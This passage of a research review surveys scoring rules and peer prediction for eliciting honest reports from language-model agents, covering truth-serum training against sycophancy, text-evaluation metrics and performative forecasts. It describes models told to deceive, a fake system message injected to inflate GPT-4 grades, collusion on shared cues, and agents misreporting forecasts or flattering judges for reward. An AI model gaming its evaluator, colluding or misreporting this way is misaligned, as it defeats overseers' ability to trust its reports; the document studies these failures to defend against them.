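| Agreement minus chance agreement | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth serum, score for answers | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
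| Mutual information | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |

Under the last three schemes, if every agent reports the opposite of what it saw, the reports carry the same information as honest ones and earn the same payment. An evaluator who never sees the truth can't use the scores to tell an honest group from one that reverses every report.

### A small model as the scorer

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to language models. Several participant models answer a question. For every pair of participants, one the source and the other the target, a further model, the expert, predicts the target's answer twice, once after seeing the source's answer and once without it. The source's reward is how much seeing its answer increases the log probability that the expert gives to the target's actual answer, summed over all targets and experts.

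The expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question. The researchers read off the probability the expert assigns to the target's text, without asking it to judge whether anything is true. The scheme also gives the expert a logarithmic score for its predictions, which could serve as a reward if the expert needed training.

The first theorem shows that when participants and experts share a common prior, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. The proof relies on the logarithmic rule being strictly proper for the experts and on the data processing inequality for the participants. A second theorem establishes approximate incentive compatibility for large pools of agents whose priors differ.

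In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without fitting a reward model. They used peer prediction scores to choose the better answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth the size of Llama. The questions came from 85 fields, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards.

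This training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. It also worked better than asking a model to rate the answers directly, even when that model had seven billion parameters. However, only one of the four participants in the experiment was told to deceive, so honest answers had the advantage of being in the majority.

### Does a weaker expert detect deception better?

Qiu and colleagues also report that peer prediction becomes more resistant to deception as participants become more capable relative to the expert. They used experts with 135 million to seven billion parameters and measured how well a participant's score predicted whether it had been told to be honest or deceptive. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

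The expert is like a juror hearing from an informant. A juror who can solve the case alone learns little from the informant. One who can't has to rely on the informant, so honest testimony makes the juror's predictions much better and misleading testimony makes them much worse.

Their other results make the relationship look less regular. When the participants were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an expert with 0.5 billion parameters scored the honest participant above the deceptive one on 80 per cent of questions. The figure was 77 per cent with a 1.5-billion-parameter expert, 44 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter expert, and 74 per cent with an expert the same size as the participants.

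Strong experts also did badly in a test of correctness. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19, but with a seven-billion-parameter expert it was -0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower. When the seven-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24. The juror analogy could explain why a capable expert would give a weak signal, but not why the signal would be negative. The theorem doesn't explain this either, since it assumes experts predict correctly. A developer would therefore need to test an expert on questions with known answers before relying on it, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

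### Training with the truth serum

Mytsyk and colleagues used Prelec's truth serum to reduce sycophancy. They sampled 64 responses from one model to the same question and treated them as the crowd. Each response contained a true-or-false answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". They used the truth-serum score as the reward in GRPO. Every training prompt included a user's opinion.

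If the whole group repeats the user's opinion and predicts that it will, nobody gains, whereas a reward for agreement would give everyone the full reward. The researchers prove that in a large enough group, an answer that follows the user has a lower expected reward than an honest one. This holds even when some of the group is sycophantic, provided the predictions account for it. Early in training they may not, in which case answers that follow the user are more common than predicted and earn extra reward.

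Before training, the main model, SmolLM3-3B, changed its answer on 23 per cent of test questions when a user stated an opinion. After training it did so on 4 per cent, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. With a reward based on the correct answers, the model changed its answer on 5 per cent of questions. Supervised training on labelled examples did slightly better still and used about one-eightieth of the compute.

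The effect was less consistent in other models. On the same test, sycophancy barely changed or rose slightly in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. It fell in Phi-3, but only at a checkpoint the researchers chose by hand, because the model later settled on giving the same answer with or without the user's opinion. They ran each experiment only once, on 100 test questions.

Mytsyk and colleagues' comparisons also cast doubt on whether the theory explains the drop in sycophancy. When they rewarded only the predictions, a score that doesn't depend on the answer, sycophancy still fell by 14 points. The robust truth serum didn't reduce sycophancy, although a simpler scheme with a weaker guarantee for small groups did. They suspect that the reduction comes from giving rarer answers larger rewards, but they note that the robust version's rewards are also much noisier.

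### A training weight instead of a reward

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference of logarithms for another purpose, to weight training steps. Three small models answer a mathematics problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Each earlier model then trains on its own response, with more weight when the response did less to help that model predict the reference.

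Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on average across three sets of problems, and the method did better than training on majority answers for every model and set. The models trained on the test problems themselves, but without seeing the solutions.

These results provide little evidence about incentives for honesty. The formula makes the model's own response more probable, most strongly when that response predicted the reference poorly, although Feng and colleagues describe these larger updates as corrections. If the weight were a reward, it would favour uninformative answers. The paper offers no theorem about incentive compatibility, so the method is better understood as a way for models to learn from each other than as a test of peer prediction.

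### Shared errors and collusion

The calculations for the two agents depend only on how the agents' observations are correlated, not on whether the program works, so a mistake that both agents make can predict a peer's report as well as the truth does. This is a serious problem for language models, which often learn from similar data. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's beliefs were wrong, their reward would preserve the error. Their 64 respondents are an extreme case, because they all come from one model.

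An agent that knows better than its peers can lose by being honest. Suppose one agent finds a flaw in a program that most agents overlook, and knows that its peer will say "yes" with probability 0.9. With the fixed scores above, its expected score is -0.154 for reporting "no" and 0.036 for reporting "yes", a misreport gain of 0.19. The guarantee fails because the scores were calculated for agents who, on seeing "no", expect the peer to say "yes" with probability only 0.6. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem doesn't cover this agent either, because it compares honesty with strategies that depend only on the agent's own answer, and this agent also knows what its peers believe.

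Agents can also coordinate through anything they all see. Suppose half of all prompts contain a user's opinion of "yes" and the other half "no", and both agents simply repeat it. If the expert overlooks the opinion, each report predicts the other perfectly, and the agents score $\ln 2$, or 0.69, compared with 0.019 for honesty. If the expert takes the opinion into account, it can predict both reports in advance, and the agents score zero. The truth serum has an advantage because its baseline comes from respondents who have read the same prompt. A weak expert could miss a subtle cue that stronger participants all recognise, so a wide capability gap may make this kind of collusion easier even if it helps against a lone deceiver.

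Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when several participants deceive. With a seven-billion-parameter expert and four participants, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but when at least half the group deceived, the deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four deceived, and the results were mixed when three did. Even then, a participant scored higher on average by being honest if the others' answers stayed the same. Each deceiver was told to write a convincing false answer but could not agree on one with the others, so this was a mild test of collusion.

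The researchers also checked whether peer prediction only rewards answers that resemble the majority's. The small experts kept their advantage with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from different model families. They also kept it against the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF, which gave misleading answers because of its training, not because it was instructed to. Similarity alone is therefore unlikely to explain these results, but they don't rule out shared mistakes among honest models.

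In some subjects, higher scores didn't go with higher accuracy, which gives some reason for concern. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and -0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because models' priors differ more outside science and mathematics. Popular misconceptions could produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

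Using more varied models may help, but only if they make different mistakes. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work finding that checking answers helps less when the checker resembles the model that wrote them. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a warning by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026) that polling models does not consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions.

Developers could also mix in some answers from a source they trust. Dasgupta and Ghosh need only a small chance of a trusted agent, because the blind agreement they want to prevent earns nothing, so a slight reward for honesty can disrupt it. Repeating a shared mistake or a common cue earns something, so more trusted answers are needed to outweigh it. In the example of the overlooked flaw, the agent that finds it does better by reporting "no" only if its peer says "yes" less than about 71 per cent of the time.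 If trusted agents always spot the flaw and the rest still say "yes" 90 per cent of the time, more than a fifth of the peers must be trusted.

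## Can scoring rules be extended from probabilities to free text?

The schemes described so far score probabilities or choices among a few fixed answers. Agents more often write free text, such as a code review or a summary of a clinical trial. Such text makes many claims, usually without giving a probability for any of them. An agent may call something "likely" without saying how likely, or leave a question out. Two texts that make the same claims can also get different scores because they differ in length, order or polish.

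Developers already apply one proper scoring rule to text when they train a language model to predict the next word. The logarithmic rule scores the probability the model gave to the word that followed. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, point out that this scores a distribution over sequences of words rather than the meaning of a particular text. "I don't know" can score below a wrong answer simply because it is rare in the training data.

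Another option is to have a language model grade the text directly. Wu and Hartline asked GPT-4 to grade students' reviews of each other's homework. They added a fake system message to every review that asked for a slightly higher score. The prompt warned GPT-4 about such tricks, but the average score still rose by 0.10 to 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, in each of three university classes.

### Turning a text into reported beliefs

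Wu and Hartline's own method, ElicitationGPT, converts a text into a set of forecasts that a proper rule can score. They built it for courses in which students and an instructor review the same homework. The instructor's review serves as the truth.

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews for one assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
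2. The model marks each instructor review as positive or negative on each point.
3. The evaluator counts how often each point is positive and uses this frequency as the prior probability.
4. The model marks the student's review in the same way. A positive opinion counts as a forecast of 1, a negative one as a forecast of 0, and silence as a forecast equal to the prior.
5. A proper scoring rule compares these forecasts with the instructor's review of the same homework.

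For each point, Wu and Hartline use a V-shaped rule, the kind that gives the strongest incentive for effort. If the instructor finds an error in the base case in 20 per cent of submissions, the scores are as follows.

| Student's review | Instructor finds an error | Instructor finds no error |
|---|---|---|
| Claims an error | 1 | 0.375 |
| Says nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Calls the base case correct | 0 | 0.625 |

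A student who hasn't read the homework expects 0.5 from any of the three, so bluffing gains nothing. One who has found an error earns 1 by reporting it. These values follow the formula in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A formula printed in Wu and Hartline's paper swaps the 0 and the 0.375, so a student who had read nothing would expect 0.575 from calling every base case correct.

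The method assumes that a student either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the prior. Wu and Hartline consider this reasonable for homework reviews, where students back up their comments with evidence. It fits language models less well, because they often have partial evidence. An agent that assigns a 30 per cent probability to an error has an expected score of 0.56 if it flatly claims the error and 0.5 if it says nothing, and it has no way to report the 30 per cent. To fix this, the evaluator would have to translate phrases such as "probably wrong" into probabilities and score them with a strictly proper rule.

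The method also rewards students for predicting the instructor's opinion. A student who finds an error that the instructor is sure to miss earns 0.375 for reporting it but 0.625 for calling the base case correct, a misreport gain of 0.25. The student's best strategy is therefore to simulate the instructor's evaluation.

### What the language model has to read correctly

Wu and Hartline prove that ElicitationGPT is proper for such all-or-nothing beliefs if the language model reads every text perfectly. Lu and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. The list of points can be wrong, because a proper rule stays proper when the points are badly chosen. The model must read the instructor's reviews correctly, but it may reverse some of the student's opinions, as long as it does so less than half the time. If it reverses an opinion with probability $q$, a student who knows of an error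 expects a score of $1-q$ from reporting it and $q$ from denying it, so honesty scores better when $q$ is below one half.

This condition must hold for every text the student might write. If the student found a wording that the model reliably misreads, a review with that wording could score higher than an honest one.

The guarantee holds for a student who hasn't looked at the homework, even if the model misreads what the student writes. The model turns any text into some set of forecasts, and to this student the instructor's opinions are a random draw from the prior. Under a proper rule, no fixed forecast beats the prior on average, so a fake system message can't earn the student more than "I don't know" would. Wu and Hartline offer no such guarantee against an informed student who exploits reading errors.

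The scores are also more useful when the language model reads well. In both undergraduate classes, student rankings from the most consistent version of ElicitationGPT had a correlation of 0.65 with the instructor's. When Wu and Hartline replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, the correlations fell to 0.18 and 0.11. They attribute the drop mainly to poor summaries, which make the scores less informative but don't reward lying.

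GPT-4 as a direct judge agreed with the instructor more closely than ElicitationGPT did in these two classes (0.84 and 0.73), but less closely in a graduate class (0.43 against 0.63). ElicitationGPT's scores tracked students' overall course grades more closely than the judge's did in all three classes. They also tracked those grades more closely than the instructor's own scores for the written reviews did in two classes, and at least as closely in the third. The classes had only 12 to 24 students each, so these comparisons are rough.

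### Fitting a proper rule to human scores

Many scoring rules are proper, and Lu and colleagues search for the one that agrees best with human graders. For each point, a rule consists of six numbers, one for each combination of the student's three possible reports and the instructor's two possible opinions. For the rule to be proper, a student who knows the truth must earn at least as much from reporting it as from anything else, and a student who knows nothing must expect at least as much from silence as from a guess. Within these limits, they choose the numbers that minimise the average squared difference from the instructor's scores. The problem is convex, so standard methods can find the best rule of this form.

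The resulting Aligned Scoring Rule correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's scores for individual reviews, compared with 0.29 for ElicitationGPT with scores averaged over points. But each assignment had only about 23 reviews, and the rule has six adjustable numbers for every point, so overfitting may explain some of the improvement.

Lu and colleagues also fitted the rule to a judge model's scores, with similar results. The proper rule then grades the reviews in place of the judge, so flattering the judge or giving it instructions doesn't help students. The fitted rule can also show what graders care about. In one assignment, the score depended heavily on students' comments about correctness and hardly at all on their comments about clarity.

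### Measuring information shared with another text

Another approach compares the agent's text with a reference text on the same subject instead of listing points. The score estimates the mutual information between the two texts, as in some peer prediction schemes. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), for example, scores a text by how well a language model can predict a peer's text from it. The reference can be imperfect, but it must contain relevant information.

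Mutual information is attractive here for the same reason as in peer prediction, the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be the agent's text, $Y$ the reference, and $\sigma$ any way of rewriting $X$ that uses no further information about the subject or the reference. Then

$$I(\sigma(X);Y)\le I(X;Y).$$

Polishing a text, padding it or exaggerating its claims therefore can't increase the information it shares with the reference. But the inequality doesn't rule out evaluator-modelling gains, which come from learning about the reference's author. If an agent learns that the author always complains about missing citations, it can increase the shared information by adding that complaint, without knowing more about the subject.

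Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so researchers estimate it with language models. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) proposes an estimator called GEM. As in Qiu and colleagues' peer prediction scheme, the score is how much the agent's text increases the log probability that a language model gives to another text, which in GEM is the reference.

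A shared writing style would also make the reference easier to predict, so another model first rewrites both texts in a standard style. A variant for reviews of research papers supplies the paper's abstract for both predictions, so reviewers earn nothing for repeating it.

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use a measure called TVD-MI, which is based on total variation distance. They show a language model, called the critic, two texts and ask whether both describe the same source. The score is the share of genuine pairs the critic accepts minus the share of mismatched pairs it accepts. In the earlier example of two agents examining a program, a critic that accepts a pair whenever the answers match would give a score of 0.075, the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme.

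Total variation is also easier to estimate safely. Robertson and Koyejo prove that an evaluator with $N$ pairs of texts can't certify more than about $2\ln N$ units of ordinary mutual information, plus a constant, without assumptions about how the texts are distributed. The corresponding limit for total variation quickly approaches 1, the highest value total variation can take. In their experiments with four kinds of attack, TVD-MI still told faithful texts from problematic ones with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.77 (chance is 0.5), while the accuracy of judge models fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

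Robertson and Koyejo warn that shared information can stop indicating quality if agents add overlap that helps nobody. For instance, when two reviewers both quote a paper's title, the critic can easily match their reviews, even if neither says anything about the paper's merits.

### How much can manipulation gain?

The data processing inequality applies to true mutual information, but the agent's reward is an estimate. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, work out how much estimation error matters. Let $S$ be the estimated score, and suppose that for every manipulation $\sigma$ under consideration, including leaving the text alone, the expected score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true mutual information. Then

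$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[S(\sigma(X),Y)] &\le I(\sigma(X);Y)+\varepsilon\\
&\le I(X;Y)+\varepsilon\\
&\le \mathbb{E}[S(X,Y)]+2\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The first step allows for the score of the manipulated text being up to $\varepsilon$ too high, the second is the data processing inequality, and the third allows for the score of the original being up to $\varepsilon$ too low. If $X$ is the honest text, no manipulation in the set can raise the expected score by more than $2\varepsilon$, so the score is approximately incentive compatible for that set. Any manipulation that destroys more than $2\varepsilon$ of the true information lowers the expected score.

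As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the condition is strong because it requires a small error for every manipulation. Suppose an estimator is accurate to within 0.02 on ordinary texts but overrates any text containing a certain phrase by 0.3. Despite the small error on ordinary texts, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.3 and the bound would allow a gain of 0.6. Training tends to select for such phrases, because outputs that contain them get higher rewards.

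For TVD-MI, part of the condition is unnecessary. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that the expected score from any critic is at most the true value, and only the best critic reaches it. A manipulated text therefore can't score above its true value on average, and an agent can gain at most the amount by which the critic underrates honest texts. That amount may still be large, because detailed texts about different subjects are easy to tell apart in principle, so their true value is close to 1. If a weak critic gives honest texts an average score of 0.5, the bound allows a gain of almost 0.5.

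### Testing the metrics

Xu and colleagues also tested the metrics on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They added a new metric that applies TVD-MI to individual statements. A language model splits the reference into separate claims and checks which of them the agent's text supports. It does the same with references on unrelated subjects. The score is the share of claims supported in the right reference minus the share supported in the unrelated ones. A text that supports six of ten claims in the right reference and one in ten elsewhere scores 0.5. Vague filler scores low because it tends to support claims in both kinds of reference.

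They ran two kinds of test. Manipulations, such as rephrasing a text, adding empty sentences or making its opinions more extreme, shouldn't raise the score. Degradations, such as deleting every other sentence or reversing the verdict, should lower it. The table shows how many tests each metric failed, along with its correlations with human ratings on the four datasets that had them.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations that failed to lower it (of 37) |
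|---|---|---|---|
| Four judge models | 0.21 to 0.63 | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 7 | 5 |
| TVD-MI | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0 | 15 |
| Statement-level metric | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0 | 3 |

On each of the four datasets, a judge model agreed with human ratings better than any other metric did, yet most manipulations raised the judges' scores. A developer who chose a metric by its agreement with human ratings would therefore pick one that is easy to manipulate. When Xu and colleagues rewrote texts to sound noncommittal, the scores from all four judges rose on all five datasets tested. Making claims more extreme, nearly the opposite change, raised scores in 19 of 20 cases. The judges may have been responding more to the polish of the rewritten texts than to the opinions in them.

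The test results depended more on what the model was asked than on which model was used. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge but none as the critic in the statement-level metric.

A metric passed a manipulation test if its score didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, so noisy metrics could pass more easily. Random scores would pass almost every time. TVD-MI's perfect record is less convincing because it also missed 15 degradations. The statement-level metric's record is more convincing because it detected 34 of the 37 degradations. It also detected reversed verdicts in all three datasets that included them, although true mutual information doesn't necessarily fall when an agent consistently reverses every verdict.

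GEM's failures were mostly small. Rephrasing reviews from a 2026 machine learning conference raised the scores GEM gave them by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues had found no significant effect of rephrasing on an earlier set of reviews. The newer test also let the rewriting model reorganise the text, which may have made it easier to match with the reference.

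The main limitation, which Xu and colleagues point out, is that they fixed the manipulations in advance. They didn't search for texts that would exploit a particular metric or train a policy against one. The statement-level metric's zero therefore applies only to the six kinds of manipulation they tested. They recommend adding an adversary that looks for ways to raise the score without adding information.

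### Accurate but incomplete texts

Suppose an agent summarises a drug trial accurately but leaves out that two patients died. The agent believes every sentence it wrote. Whether the summary as a whole is honest depends on how readers interpret the omission. If they take it to mean that nothing went wrong, the summary makes a false claim. If they infer nothing from it, the agent has still withheld what it knows.

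When a review doesn't mention a point, Wu and Hartline take a student reviewer to know nothing about it and an instructor to approve of it, because an instructor would normally mention a fault. A designer must therefore choose a list of points and a meaning for silence before defining an honest text as one whose statements and silences all match the agent's beliefs.

ElicitationGPT usually rewards disclosure, but the size of the reward depends on how it combines the scores for individual points. In the earlier example, a student who finds an error and doesn't mention it earns 0.5 on that point instead of 1. If the final score is an average over 20 points, the omission lowers it by only 0.025. Wu and Hartline also tested a version that scores each topic only on the point where the review's stated opinion has the highest expected score. Under that version, if a student finds two equally rare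 errors in the same topic, reporting one of them earns as much as reporting both.

The statement-level metric gives every claim in the reference equal weight. If the reference makes ten claims about the trial, leaving out the deaths lowers the score by 0.1, as much as leaving out the trial's location. The Aligned Scoring Rule could in principle correct this by learning from human scores which points matter most.

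In Xu and colleagues' degradation tests, deleting every other sentence lowered the statement-level score on all seven datasets. The metric failed three times, each time on "surface reports", fluent texts that a model wrote from limited material such as a paper's abstract, a news story's opening or just the question. The judge models sometimes preferred these texts to the originals. On medical questions, surface reports raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by 1.18 standard deviations and GPT-5-mini's by 1.01.

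None of these methods gives an agent a reason to disclose something the reference doesn't contain or help to predict. ElicitationGPT and the statement-level metric also don't penalize an invented claim about something the reference doesn't address. Both problems grow as agents come to know more than the people who write the references. Xu and colleagues suggest using richer references, such as reports from expert panels or the results of debates.

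## What if the report or action changes the outcome being scored?

Proper scoring rules assume that a forecaster can't influence the event it forecasts. That assumption fails when someone acts on the forecast. For example, a developer might ask an agent how likely each of two bug fixes is to work, then try only the one the agent rates higher. The agent's report then determines which forecast the developer checks.

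Suppose the agent believes that fix A works with probability 0.8 and fix B with probability 0.05. The developer applies whichever fix the agent reports as more likely to work, and the reward is 1 minus the Brier loss on the forecast for that fix. If the agent reports honestly, the developer applies A and the agent's expected reward is $1-0.8\times0.2=0.84$. If it reports 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, the developer applies B and its expected reward is $1-0.05\times0.95=0.9525$. Misreporting raises the expected reward by 0.1125 and lowers the chance of a working program from 80 to 5 per cent.

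The agent forecasts B honestly, and nobody tests its lie about A. It gains because B's result is easier to predict than A's. An honest forecast of probability $p$ has an expected reward of $1-p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1. The agent therefore gets the same expected reward for choosing a fix that is sure to fail as for choosing one that is sure to work.

### Paying for success as well as accuracy

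*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) pairs each scoring rule with a decision rule, which determines what the designer does after each report. It builds on Othman and Sandholm's 2010 proof that no scoring rule is strictly proper when the decision rule is deterministic. For example, two agents might both give A a probability of 0.8, while one gives B 0.05 and the other gives it 0.1. The designer applies A in both cases and learns nothing about B. If one honest report paid more on average, both agents would send it. Under a proper rule the two reports must therefore pay the same, so neither agent has a strict incentive to be honest about B.

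A weaker guarantee, quasi-strict properness, requires a strict incentive for honesty only about the action the designer takes. Othman and Sandholm found a rule with this property for a designer who always picks the action with the highest reported probability of success. An agent that reports probability $r$ for that action receives $2r-r^2$ if the action succeeds and $-r^2$ if it fails. If the agent honestly reports its probability $p$, its expected reward is $p^2$, which is 0.64 for A and 0.0025 for B, so the lie about A no longer increases its expected reward.

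Damani and colleagues used the same formula, $a-(r-a)^2$, to train models to state their confidence. It suits both problems because a model that chooses an answer also chooses the event its confidence is scored on.

To use this rule, the designer must decide which outcome counts as success. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, attributes a second impossibility result to Othman and Sandholm: if a designer always takes their preferred action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can give a single agent even the weaker guarantee.

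When there are more than two outcomes, the designer needs a utility, a number that measures how good each outcome is. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. They prove that the proper rules are those that give or sell the expert shares in the designer's project. Each share pays, say, $1 per unit of utility. If the price rises with the number of shares bought, the expert buys until the next share costs as much as they expect it to pay, so the number they buy reveals the utility they expect.

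Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, reporting $r$ amounts to buying $2r$ shares for a total of $r^2$, and each share pays 1 if the fix works. An agent that believes A works with probability 0.8 buys 1.6 shares for 0.64 and expects them to pay 1.28.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that such a rule can strictly encourage the expert to reveal the expected utility of the recommended action's outcome, but nothing else about that outcome. Rewarding accurate predictions of anything else, such as the spread of outcomes, would favour actions whose outcomes are easy to predict. In one of their examples, the best action leads to any of $m$ outcomes with equal probability, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier rule, an expert expects a score of 1 for recommending the bad action and only $1/m$ for the best one.

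Shares tie the agent's reward to whatever the designer measures, so if the measure is a reviewer's approval, the agent gains from anything that wins approval. Hudson adds that the scheme can fail when the outcome changes the designer's preferences or their ability to report them honestly. With several experts, the designer must also prevent short-selling, which would let an expert profit when the project goes badly.

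### Leaving the decision partly to chance

Chen and Kash show that a designer can obtain honest forecasts for every action by taking each one with some positive probability and adjusting the scores. In the simplest version, the designer scores the forecast for the chosen action with a strictly proper rule, then divides the score by the probability of choosing that action. Let $D_i(r)$ be the probability of choosing action $i$ after report $r$, and $\bar S(r_i;p_i)$ the expected score of the forecast for that action. The agent then expects

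$$\sum_i D_i(r)\,\frac{\bar S(r_i;p_i)}{D_i(r)}=\sum_i \bar S(r_i;p_i).$$

Dividing the score by the probability of applying the chosen fix cancels the agent's influence on the decision. Suppose the developer applies the fix reported as likelier to work 99 per cent of the time and the other fix 1 per cent of the time. An honest agent expects $0.84+0.9525=1.7925$, and reporting 0.04 for A lowers that total by 0.5776. Without the division, the agent would expect 0.841 from honesty and 0.946 from the lie, so it would score better by lying.

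In this example, randomising lowers the chance of a working program only from 80 to 79.25 per cent, but it does far more harm when a bad action would be disastrous. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking such an action at random and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Training also needs very large amounts of data when some actions have very small probabilities. When the developer applies the unlikely fix, the score is multiplied by 100, which makes the training signal noisy.

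### Forecasts that change events by being published

A forecast can also influence an event without anyone using it to choose between listed actions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money based partly on the forecast. Researchers call such predictions performative.

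Suppose the probability of a run is $0.49+0.3r$ when the newspaper publishes forecast $r$. If it publishes 0.7, the probability is also 0.7, so the forecast matches what the agent believes after making it. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty. The agent's expected loss under the Brier rule is then 0.21. If the newspaper publishes 0.85 instead, the probability of a run rises to 0.745 and the expected loss falls to 0.201. The forecast is now further from the actual probability, but the agent gains more by making the event predictable than it loses by misreporting.

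They prove that this can happen under any strictly proper rule, even when the forecast influences the outcome so weakly that there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild conditions, the best report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. Near a fixed point, the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the distance from it, so the penalty for a small departure is tiny. The same departure usually changes the event's predictability in proportion to its size, so a small move in one direction or the other raises the expected score.

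Let $f(r)$ be the probability that results from publishing $r$, and $G$ the convex curve of honest expected scores. For a yes-or-no event, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$r-f(r)=f'(r)\,\frac{G'(r)}{G''(r)}.$$

For the Brier rule, the right-hand side is $f'(r)(r-0.5)$. In the bank example this gives $0.3\times0.35=0.105$, the gap between the forecast and the actual probability. Oesterheld and colleagues found a similar average error when they simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly generated influence. Across 948 runs, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

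A designer can reduce the error by choosing a curve for which $G'/G''$ is small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no events, some scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided the influence has a known limit. Their solution uses exponential curves. If $G'(r)=e^{kr}$, the error is at most the influence divided by $k$, so when the influence is 0.3, setting $k=30$ keeps the error to at most 0.01. Chan's earlier *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) considered yes-or-no predictions with particular forms of influence.

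A small misreport then lowers the expected score about 148 times as much at a probability of 2/3 as at 1/2, so an agent trained on this rule might learn to forecast well only in part of the probability range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has very uneven stakes, which grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

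An honest agent may still have several fixed points to choose from. In their version of the bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if made. Under the Brier rule, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss, 0.09, so the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the one that is likely to spare the bank.

Training can avoid rewarding influence if each update treats the outcome as fixed. In the linear bank example, the developer could publish 0.85, see that runs occur with probability 0.745, and train the model to forecast that number. Publishing 0.745 gives a probability of about 0.714, and repeating the process brings the forecast towards the fixed point, 0.7. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the process reaches. Hudson warns that a model might still learn to exploit its influence, for example if it searches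 for the forecast with the highest expected score, or if developers keep whichever models score best.

### Scoring predictors against each other

One way to avoid performative prediction is to ask what would happen after each possible response. The forecast can't influence the outcome once the response is fixed, but it can influence which response the designer chooses, as in the example of the two fixes. Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and give each its own score minus the average score of the others, so the final scores always add up to zero. The designer then chooses the response with the most favourable forecast from any predictor.

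The table applies this to the two fixes. Both predictors know the true probabilities and report 0.05 for B.

| First predictor's forecast for A | Second predictor's forecast for A | Fix applied | First predictor's expected score | Second predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | A | -0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | B | 0 | 0 |

A predictor that understates A's chances loses if the other predictor is honest. If both understate them, either can gain 0.58 by switching to an honest report, so both lying isn't an equilibrium. Making the outcome more predictable doesn't help either predictor, because it raises both scores equally.

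Hudson proves that this scheme is quasi-strictly proper. In every equilibrium, the designer takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and all predictors are honest about that action. The designer doesn't need to specify a utility for each outcome in the scoring rule. Hudson also proves that any scheme with this guarantee that treats all outcomes, actions and agents alike must use zero-sum scores.

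The proofs assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose fix A works with probability 0.8 and fix B with probability 0.75, but one predictor wrongly gives B only 0.3. A better-informed rival can report 0.81 for B, which leads the designer to apply B, the worse fix. The rival gains about 0.20 because its forecast for B is much closer to the true probability than the other predictor's. Chen and Kash describe the same manipulation in decision markets, where traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast. Two copies of a model that always send identical reports pose another problem, since both score zero whatever they report.

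Hudson tested the scheme in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated designer favoured actions with high predicted utility. Hudson trained models with updates that accounted for how the forecast would affect the designer's choice. With ordinary scoring, the models became more accurate about the actions the designer took, but their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell, and the designer's utility stopped rising. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and utility kept rising.

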